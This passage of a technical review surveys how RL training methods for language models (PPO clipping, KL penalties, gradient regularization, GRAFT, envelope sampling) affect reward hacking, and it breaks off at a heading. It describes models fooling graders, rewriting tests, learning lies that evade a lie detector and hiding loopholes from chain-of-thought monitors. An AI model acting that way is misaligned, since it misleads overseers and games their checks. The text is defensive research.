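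Flattening the objective beyond a limit does not keep the ratio within that limit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so the first gradient step is identical to an unclipped one and can be arbitrarily large. Even after an action's own gradient has vanished, updates based on other actions change the shared weights and can push its ratio further. When Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios kept exceeding PPO's limit. The average KL divergence stayed low in well-tuned runs, but they argue that this depends more on the procedure used to optimise the objective, including its learning rate, than on the clipped objective itself.

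For language models, several recent methods replace or repair ratio clipping. *TROLL* (2025) projects each new policy back into a true trust region. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blocks an update only when the whole distribution over next words has moved too far. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but converts a divergence limit into an interval that depends on how probable the action was. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth penalty that pulls a policy back once it has left the region. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) also finds that ratio clipping doesn't explicitly enforce a trust region, and proposes an approximation that does so with little compute.

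All this work exists because a ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Raising a word's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles it, so PPO's objective stops increasing long before that point, even though the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Cutting another word's probability from 90% to 73% keeps the ratio inside the allowed range, but the divergence is 0.09, nearly 300 times as large.

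This difference could matter for exploitation, because an undiscovered exploit starts out as a rare action. Suppose an agent uses an exploit with a probability of 0.1% and is always rewarded for it. If clipping held exactly, that probability could grow by 20% per round and would reach 50% in about 34 rounds. Under a KL limit of 0.01, it could grow more than thirteenfold in the first update and reach 50% in about 11 rounds. Neither limit stops the growth, and a better trust region would speed up the spread of a rare exploit along with that of any other rare, useful action. These figures are calculated for a single choice. Testing the effect would require a language model with a planted exploit and two training runs that differ only in the kind of limit.

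### Cliff Diving and its caveat

The best-known evidence that PPO avoids cliffs is Sullivan and colleagues' 2022 study, which mapped the returns of 27 standard environments. These cliffs are in parameter space, and no overseer set them.

To find cliffs, the researchers saved checkpoints of the agents at regular points in training and estimated the policy gradient at each one from a million steps of experience. They then moved the weights along that gradient and measured the return along the way. A checkpoint counted as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within the first tenth of the distance searched and the fall was at least a quarter of the range of returns seen in that environment. The second condition was meant to screen out noise.

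From these they took 12 cliff checkpoints and 12 others, and trained briefly from each with two algorithms. One was PPO. The other was A2C (advantage actor-critic), an older policy gradient method without ratio clipping. They measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after 2,048 steps of training, repeated this ten times per checkpoint, and tried eight combinations of learning rate and batch length. The average changes in return fell in these ranges:

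| | Cliff checkpoints | Other checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C lost return at the cliffs in all eight combinations and gained elsewhere in seven, which is good evidence that the cliffs are real and an unclipped method can fall off them. The case for PPO is less clear because its return hardly changed anywhere. At ordinary checkpoints, PPO gained at most 0.4%, while A2C gained up to 4.4%. An algorithm that barely changes the policy will avoid cliffs whether or not it can detect them. The researchers also chose some settings to make the steps long enough to reach a cliff, so the experiment does not show how often a well-tuned agent would reach one.

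It also doesn't show that clipping made the difference. Sullivan and colleagues leave that question open and cite Engstrom and colleagues, who listed nine details in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely mentions or omits. They trained agents with every combination of four of these details: clipping the value estimates, rescaling the rewards, initializing the weights in a special way, and lowering the learning rate over time. The last three each had a significant effect on the final return. Adding or removing such details changed performance more than switching between PPO's and TRPO's update rules.

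Some of these details could affect a penalty cliff directly. The standard code also clips rewards, usually to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10. Suppose an overseer catches one violation in a hundred and imposes a penalty of 2,500, for an expected penalty of 25. If the code clips that penalty to 10, the expected penalty falls to 0.1, and a violation that wasn't worth the risk can become worthwhile. An experiment comparing PPO with TRPO near an oversight boundary could therefore apply different penalties to the two agents. The researcher would have to hold these details fixed to isolate the effect of the trust region.

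### Do flat optima make the reward more accurate?

Trust regions limit the size of each update, while gradient regularization influences which of several maxima training reaches. Ackermann and colleagues argue that gradient regularization steers a model towards behaviour where the reward is accurate, and they present it as an alternative to the KL penalty.

Their argument has three steps. First, penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the weights reduce the return only slightly. Second, at a flat maximum, similar actions tend to receive similar observed rewards, under the assumptions described earlier (a bell-curve policy with fixed spread and a smooth observed reward). Third, the argument assumes that the *true* reward never changes faster than some rate $c$ per unit of distance between actions. The true rewards of two actions within a distance $h$ can then differ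 by at most $ch$, so a larger observed difference must contain an error.

They turn this into a lower bound. Let $P$ be the chance that two actions drawn from the policy are within $h$ of each other and yet differ in observed reward by more than $K$, where $K > ch$. Then the observed reward's error in predicting which of two actions is better, measured by a standard loss and compared with the error of the true reward, is at least

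$$2\,\big(s(K) - s(ch)\big)^2\, P, \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With $K = 2$, $ch = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$, this is about 0.013. A policy that visits fewer such pairs has a smaller guaranteed error.

This argument has two limitations when applied to oversight. Its assumption about the true reward fails where there is a real cliff in what the designers want. If going one km/h faster turns a safe bend into a fatal one, the steep drop in reward is accurate, and a method that treats steepness as a sign of error would wrongly treat it as one. The bound also doesn't imply that a reward is accurate where it is flat, only that it is wrong where it is steep. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could therefore favour a maximum that is flat and wrong, though they saw no case of this in their experiments.

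The reward around a gap in monitoring could easily be flat. If a reviewer never looks at payments of 100 or less, an agent that splits one large payment into small ones can vary the amounts, dates and recipients without losing any reward. The shape of the reward would therefore not steer the optimizer away from splitting payments.

The experiments are on language models and look considerably better than the theory alone would suggest. In the clearest one, small Qwen 2.5 models learned to solve school mathematics problems while another language model, which had the correct answers, graded them. Without regularization, the models learned to confuse the grader with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. The accuracies on unseen problems, under a strict check, were:

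| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger model lost nearly all of its ability without regularization and gained 30 points with it. The length of the gradient rose when hacking began, as the argument predicts. Gradient regularization again did best when the task was to follow general instructions and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers. A 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 59.2% with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. Regularization added little computation, about 0.09 seconds per update compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the answers.

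A second result bears more directly on whether the route of training matters, because two procedures with the same theoretical optimum produced different models. *Reference resets* periodically move the KL penalty's reference to the current policy, which in theory is equivalent to weakening the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a summarisation task by training with a range of penalty weights, and no single weight matched the resets. In three of four models, resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed reference. In the fourth, they made no real difference.

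The researchers attribute this to a drift towards flatter regions. Late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error all fell. The researchers measured sharpness as the worst loss of return under 32 random changes of the weights. The joint decline fits their explanation, but a common cause, such as longer training within each round, could produce the same pattern.

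### A loophole that flatness did not prevent

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result from a different test in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Using the loophole raised the observed reward. They compared ordinary training with gradient regularisation and with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), another technique that favours flat optima, and measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

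Their own method, trusted-direction projection, restricts the direction of each update. It begins with a short period of supervised training on clean data. For every weight matrix, the researchers take the change that this training produced and use a singular value decomposition to break it into separate directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. They keep the top $K$ directions, where $K$ is the *rank*, and then project every reinforcement learning gradient $G$ onto them:

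$$G_{\text{trusted}} = U \Lambda U^{\top} G$$

The columns of $U$ are the trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ weights each one by its share of the clean change. The method discards any part of the gradient outside the span of these directions. In a layer with 2,000 outputs, a rank-10 update can use only 10 of the 2,000 directions.

| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
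|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After one epoch (one pass through the training data), both flatness methods were clearly better than ordinary training, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that they worked. By the end of the second epoch, the true reward was zero for all three methods.

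A gap that Ackermann and colleagues had pointed out may explain why gradient regularization worked against an easily fooled grader but failed here. Fooling a grader with odd formatting may depend on exact details, which would make it a sharp optimum, while a loophole in the prompt may work however the model words its answer. This is a guess, because Deng and colleagues did not measure the flatness of the loophole. The strength of the regularization could also explain part of the difference, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best value for each model they trained on instructions. The result does show that gradient regularization can delay an exploit without preventing it.

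Projection held the true reward steady over the same period, but its effect on hacking depended on the rank. Rank 1, the most restrictive, did not reach the level of hacking seen in ordinary training within 400 updates. The tradeoff was a slightly lower peak than rank 10, 0.522 against 0.541. Ranks 5 and 10 left the model more room to learn and stayed free of hacking for about 200 updates. The batch settings imply roughly 95 updates per epoch, so the two-epoch scores in the table would come from about update 190, just before that period ended. The encouraging figures in the last column may therefore reflect only a longer delay before hacking for the higher ranks. Rank 1 might also reach the level of hacking seen in ordinary training if training continued past 400 updates.

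The projection is based on the idea that hacking changes the network in unfamiliar directions. In a clean run, the main direction of change at update 80 had an average similarity of around 0.8 to that at update 20, where 1 means identical. In a run where the model learned to hack, the average was about 0.2 lower, and similarity was below 0.1 in some layers. This is a useful warning sign, but it comes from one model and one loophole in a study the researchers call preliminary. A different exploit might use the same directions as honest work, in which case the projection would not block it. For example, an agent that has learned to write correct code can use the same skill to rewrite the tests.

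### Containing the exploit and then deleting it

Unlike the methods discussed so far, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) does not try to stop the policy from reaching an exploit. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, designed it for training with a monitor that detects some kinds of cheating but cannot detect others.

The developer freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of new neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active while the model attempts its tasks. If the monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. If the monitor doesn't flag it, both adapters learn from it. The model also trains on a separate, hack-free task with only the retain adapter active, so that it still works without the forget adapter, which the developer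 deletes after training.

The monitor's verdict never changes the reward, so the agent gains nothing by evading it, but the verdict does change the average with which attempts are compared. Suppose four attempts at a problem include two flagged cheats and an honest success, each with reward 1, and an honest failure with reward 0. Ordinary GRPO compares all four with their average of 0.75, so the honest success has an advantage of only 0.25 before rescaling. GRAFT leaves the flagged attempts out of the average, which lowers it to 0.5 and raises the honest success's advantage to 0.5.

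The main experiment used Countdown-Code, in which a model must combine given numbers into a target value and return a solution and the code that tests it. The observed reward checks only whether the solution passes the returned test. The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The researchers limited the monitor to detecting trivial tests. They began from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that already cheated on 4.7% of attempts, to ensure reinforcement learning would find the hacks.

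Penalizing flagged attempts eliminated trivial tests, but the model learned to remove the rule about using numbers once, which it did on about 26% of attempts. Larger and smaller penalties gave much the same result. This follows from the enforcement condition $G > pF$, since the size of a fine doesn't matter when the chance of being caught is zero. Ward and colleagues note that a developer who relied on this monitor might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

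With GRAFT, the model used trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, including kinds the monitor could not detect. In a version of the task that allows no cheating, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Routing was essential, because when the researchers trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts.

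Deleting the detected cheats can also leave a model without the undetected ones. In Countdown-Code, this is because the undetected kinds never spread. A model that already earns full reward with trivial tests gains nothing by also removing a rule, so training does not reinforce that behaviour. For cases where undetected cheats do occur, Ward and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms, though they describe their evidence for both as limited. The forget adapter may already make such cheats likely, so that they cause smaller updates to the retain adapter, or it may absorb most of each update because it already contains features useful for cheating.

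They also trained a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns a hidden bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed", and training with a penalty taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. GRAFT had the lowest cheating rate of any method across the six environments, but here the researchers also applied a penalty to a small share of the training. When the retain adapter was never trained on its own, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two environments.

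These results are closer to prevention than to delay, at least for the finished model. The agent may still behave badly during training, which would be a serious drawback if its training actions affected real accounts or people. If a developer kept training the cleaned model with the same reward, that reward would favour cheating as much as before.

GRAFT can also fail outright if the full model comes to cheat on every attempt, because there are then no honest attempts to reinforce. Some skills needed for the intended task may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is deleted, and in several settings GRAFT did worse on that task than a simple penalty. Deleting the adapter may also leave undetected cheats in place if they have little in common with the detected ones.

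Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) limit their claims in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* to small models and simple monitors. Each reinforcement learning task involved a single answer, and the researchers chose environments in which penalties were known to backfire. They did not test language models as monitors, which are likely to be used in real training and have less predictable blind spots than a rule that looks for trivial tests. Having some labelled examples of cheating also seems important. In *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a version without them suppressed about 63% of hacking, while methods with labels had removed nearly all of it.

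## Does a KL penalty prevent exploitation or postpone it?

A KL penalty changes which policy is optimal, unlike trust regions and gradient regularization. If the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is large enough relative to the reward from an exploit, the exploit stays rare however long training runs. A small penalty weight mostly delays the exploit, and several recent recipes for training agents have dropped the penalty.

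### Where the optimal policy comes from

For a single decision, the developer maximises the expected reward minus the weighted divergence from the reference:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a) = 1$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. It adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

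$$r(a) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(a)$ gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) + r(a)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiating both sides then gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. When we compare two actions, $Z$ cancels:

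$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

An action that has zero probability under the reference policy therefore keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. This rarely rules out an exploit for a language model, which gives almost every sequence of words some small probability. For two actions that the reference policy does take, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by the exponential of their reward gap divided by $\beta$, so halving $\beta$ squares that factor.

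### An undetected lie that pays

Suppose a model gets a reward of 2 for an undetected lie and 1 for the truth. The reference policy lies undetected 1% of the time and otherwise tells the truth. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of lying, which start at 1 to 99, by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the model lies about 7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the model lies almost every time.

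To see how long this takes, we need a model of training as well as of its end point. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the penalty acts like a spring. It pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back towards their reference value, with a force proportional to $\beta$ and to the distance already moved. Suppose the reward pushes the log-odds of lying up by 1 per unit of training time. After time $t$ they have risen by $(1 - e^{-\beta t})/\beta$, which gives:

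| β | Share of lies at the optimum | Time until half of all answers are lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 7% | never |

The reward is the same in every row. With a KL weight of $\beta = 0.1$, lying is delayed by about a third, but the agent eventually lies almost as often as it would without the penalty. Raising the weight to 0.5 keeps lying at 7% permanently. The optimal policy lies more than half the time when $\beta$ is below about 0.22.

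Making an undetected lie 10,000 times rarer in the reference policy allows a penalty only three times weaker. If the reference told such a lie once in a million answers instead of once in a hundred, the dividing line would fall from 0.22 to 0.07.

The KL penalty has one advantage over a fine because it applies even to lies the detector misses. Switching entirely to undetected lies incurs a penalty of $\beta \ln 100$, or 2.3 at $\beta = 0.5$. But a useful new skill that is equally rare in the reference policy incurs the same penalty.

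### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses the same two rewards, plus −1 for a lie that a detector catches. Its dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

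The detector is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. They simulated cheap labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags the lie for an expert. The detector affected training only through these labels. They then trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the labels using GRPO or DPO. GPT-4o judged how often the finished models lied.

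If the detector's hit rate (the share of lies it catches) is $p$, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns $2 - 3p$ per lie on average. That is less than the truth earns when $p$ exceeds one third. Yet when the hit rate was below about 70%, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. These models had learned to tell lies that the training detector almost always missed.

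DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detector hit rates, and the share rose only gradually as the detector got weaker. Since DPO and GRPO with a KL penalty share the same theoretical optimum, the gap is evidence that how a model is trained toward that optimum matters. GRPO can find lies that pass the detector among the model's own samples, while DPO trains on only one fixed pair of answers per question. Flawed feedback can still harm DPO models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that answer quality under DPO and similar methods also rises and then falls as the model moves away from its reference.

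The effect of $\beta$ under GRPO depended on the detector:

- At a hit rate of about 68%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05. The share of lies fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose.
- At a hit rate of about 91%, the models were mostly honest and $\beta$ made much less difference.

Cundy and Gleave conclude that the KL penalty, which developers often think of as a guard against garbled text, is "partially responsible" for the model not learning to deceive. The reweighting formula suggests why the penalty can't be the whole explanation. At their default $\beta$ of 0.1, even if the reference model lied undetected in only one of 1,000 answers, the optimal policy would lie in 96% of its answers. If the models stayed honest at that $\beta$, either the reward model gave undetected lies less than the full reward or training stopped short of the optimum.

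Cundy and Gleave favour the first explanation for the 91% detector. Few lies get past it, so the reward model gets too few examples to learn which lies earn more. As this explanation predicts, a reward model trained directly on the true rewards did make GRPO models deceptive at higher hit rates. But the share of undetected lies it recognised rose only moderately, from 35% at a hit rate of 88% to 55% at 70%, while lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. They doubt that the improvement in recognition explains all of the increase in lying.

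The experiment has several limits. It uses one dataset, a fixed rule in place of human labellers, and test questions from the same distribution as the training questions. The Llama models had already had honesty training. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, and larger models could learn to exploit the labels from fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave also question whether strong KL penalties are practical in frontier training, where developers use increasingly low KL weights.

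### Is the penalty just early stopping?

An older experiment suggests that a KL penalty has little effect beyond stopping the policy sooner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models and then trained GPT-3-style models to maximise the smaller ones' scores. As training continued, the gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed

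$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and any further movement away from the starting policy makes the answers worse.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score at a given distance stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run earlier would have. The penalty also widened the gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score, so they left it out of their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

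The lying example behaves the same way. A run without a penalty reaches 7% lies after 2 units of time, and a developer who stopped it there would have the same model that $\beta = 0.5$ eventually produces. But the penalised run stays at 7%, while the other continues to 100% if it isn't stopped. A developer who can't measure lying doesn't know when to stop or which $\beta$ to choose.

Gao and colleagues also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why. This is weak evidence that a trust region may do more than slow the policy down, since it is a side observation from one setup.

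They also caution against using KL distance to measure how much a policy has exploited its reward. Picking the best of 1,000 sampled answers moves a policy only about 6 nats of KL, whereas reinforcement learning needs far more to reach a similar score. A well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

### Rewards with extreme errors

For some rewards, no value of $\beta$ is large enough to give the finite $Z$ that the reweighting formula requires. This happens when the reward has no upper limit and extreme values are not rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what can go wrong, treating the observed reward as the true value plus an error. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$.

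They prove that if the observed reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach any target average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference in KL divergence. For example, suppose the reference earns a reward above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 2 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.006. Getting the same gain from rewards above a million requires only 0.00001. If the probability were $e^{-x}$ instead, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to one in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 1, and getting the same gain from larger rewards would not require less.

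When the error produces these extreme rewards, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy on the true value. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They note that many other policies also score highly, and that training dynamics determine which one an agent reaches.

If the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, a KL penalty works well. As $\beta$ shrinks, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit, provided it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They doubt that the errors are independent, because Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimisation, which light-tailed independent errors would not cause.

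Capping the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart but not ordinary exploitation. The reward in the lying example never exceeds 2, yet the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ still lies almost every time. A cap can also do harm where large outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge losses if the developer clipped its reward.

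### A penalty that rises faster with rarity

*Correlated Proxies* argues for replacing the KL divergence. It notes that designers choose a reward because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. It therefore defines a reasonable proxy as an observed reward that correlates positively with the hidden reward over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Its definition of reward hacking, described earlier, applies only to such proxies.

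The labelling scheme with a lie detector meets this definition. Suppose the base policy lies in 3.1% of answers and the detector catches 68% of the lies, so 1% of answers are again undetected lies. If the hidden reward is 1 for the truth and 0 for any lie, its correlation with the observed reward is 0.59. The observed reward tracks honesty fairly well under the base policy, but maximising it still leads to constant lying.

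The paper proves a lower bound on how much the hidden reward improves. With $\kappa$ for the correlation, $\Delta J$ for a change in return relative to the base policy, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{hidden}}}{\sigma_{\text{hidden}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{observed}}}{\sigma_{\text{observed}}} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

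The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ under the new policy, where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the shares of time the new and base policies spend on each combination of situation and action. If the right-hand side is positive, the hidden reward must have risen.

The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behaviour far more than KL does. If a policy switches entirely to an action that the base policy takes 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the base policy takes that action once in 10,000 times, the values are 9.2 and 9,999. In the lying example, a penalty on the square root of $\chi^2$, with the weight suggested by the theorem, eliminates detected lies, while undetected lies rise only from 1% to 1.7%. Honesty rises from 96.9% to 98.3%, compared with 97.6% under the best possible KL weight.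 The suggested weight depends on the correlation, so the developer would need some measurements of the hidden reward to set it.

The second change concerns what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies take in the same situation, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy on that measure while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalised differences in the situations and actions that each policy actually reaches, which they estimated with an extra network. The median hidden rewards over five runs were:

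| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

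The ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in every environment, which is considerable evidence in its favour. In pandemic response and glucose control, though, it did so by keeping the policy about as good as the one it started from. For language model answers, the two penalties differ only in which divergence they use, because each answer counts as a single decision, and the gap between their results is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The table also overstates how well every penalty works, because it shows each one at the weight that scored best on the hidden reward, which a developer can't normally see.

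### Penalising only the suspicious samples

A uniform KL penalty slows learning of the intended task as well as exploitation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured this slowdown in image-generation models. After 2,000 steps of training to draw a requested number of objects, a model with a KL weight of 0.04 was right 41% of the time, compared with 77% for a model without a penalty.

GARDO applies the penalty only to the images whose reward looks least trustworthy, about 10% of each batch. It finds them by comparing each image's rank under the training reward with its rank under two other reward models. An image that ranks much higher under the training reward is a likely exploit. The method also periodically resets the reference to the current policy and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

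In one experiment, the reward measured how accurately an image displayed a given text. Training without a KL penalty raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.92, but a quality score not used in training fell from 9.70 to 8.32. With a uniform KL penalty, the quality score was 9.89, but accuracy reached only 0.86. GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.92 and a quality score of 9.75.

When training continued from 600 to 1,400 steps, GARDO's accuracy rose to 0.96, but its quality fell to 9.51, below the starting model's score. Reference resets, which weaken the penalty over time, may contribute to this. GARDO also will not select a kind of image for the penalty if the training reward and the other reward models all overrate it.

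### Correcting the reward before training

Developers can also correct the reward instead of changing the penalty. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs an expert should label when there is time to check only a few. Usually the expert labels a sample of the current model's outputs, but this misses rare exploits. In the lying example, 100 answers from the reference policy contain one undetected lie on average, compared with about 60 in 100 answers from the policy optimised with $\beta = 0.2$.

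Their method, *envelope sampling*, starts from the model that the flawed reward would produce. It draws outputs from that model, favouring the rarer ones, so that the sample covers the policies that could result if the reward were somewhat different. Experts label this sample, and the developer corrects the reward before the real training starts.

The researchers tested this on trivia questions where the user believes a wrong answer and an automated judge rewards agreement. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising against the judge, at a weight equivalent to $\beta = 0.25$, raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, whereas 256 labels from the envelope cut it to 2.1%. The researchers calculated the optimal policies exactly from the reweighting formula, so these figures exclude any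 effect that training dynamics might have.

The paper's experiments also include real training, with DPO, on a model that writes clinical notes. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. After corrections based on eight ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. With eight notes from the envelope, it fell to 1.0%. Another language model labelled the notes, which physicians would normally do. The approach also requires labellers who can recognise an exploit, which may be difficult for a lie designed to pass review.

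### Which training recipes still use a KL penalty?

Many recent open recipes leave out the KL penalty, mostly to let the model learn faster. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a penalty weight $\beta$ of just 0.001 pulled the model strongly back towards its reference in the second stage of training. The developers then set $\beta$ to zero throughout. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement".

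Lambert also describes a direct test from TMax, a recipe for agents that use the command line. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. Like the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes, the final recipe limits only drift from the sampling policy. That limit does not anchor the agent to its original behaviour.

Another reason Lambert gives for the change is that rewards from automatic checks are much harder to over-optimise than learned reward models. That depends on the quality of the checks. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to inspect their generated tasks, and it flagged 76% of the checks as too weak to enforce a correct solution. They used the same model to repair the faulty tasks before training. A team that skipped this step and also dropped the KL penalty would have little to stop an agent from exploiting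 the weak checks.

Some developers keep a small penalty for other reasons. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a recipe for training agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that removing it made the policy much less random and made offline test scores less predictive of success on live tasks. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model that writes database queries lost most of its randomness within 40 steps without a penalty. Accuracy kept improving for longer when the developers set the penalty's weight to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

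Neither recipe's test measured exploitation. A penalty that ends partway through training can only postpone exploitation. In the lying example, a model trained at $\beta = 0.5$ levels off at 7% lies. If the developer then sets $\beta$ to zero, the model reaches 50% lies after another 2.6 units of time. A model that starts from the reference with $\beta$ at zero takes 4.6 units.

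## Can a KL penalty hide exploitation from reviewers?

A KL penalty applies to everything a language model writes, including its reasoning before the answer. Developers often have a monitor, usually another language model, read this *chain of thought* and flag signs of cheating. The monitor can only catch what appears in the reasoning, so the reasoning needs to be *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model then does. In a small study from June 2026, models exploited loopholes with and without a KL penalty, but their reasoning mentioned the loophole less often with the penalty.

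### Unsolvable problems with known loopholes

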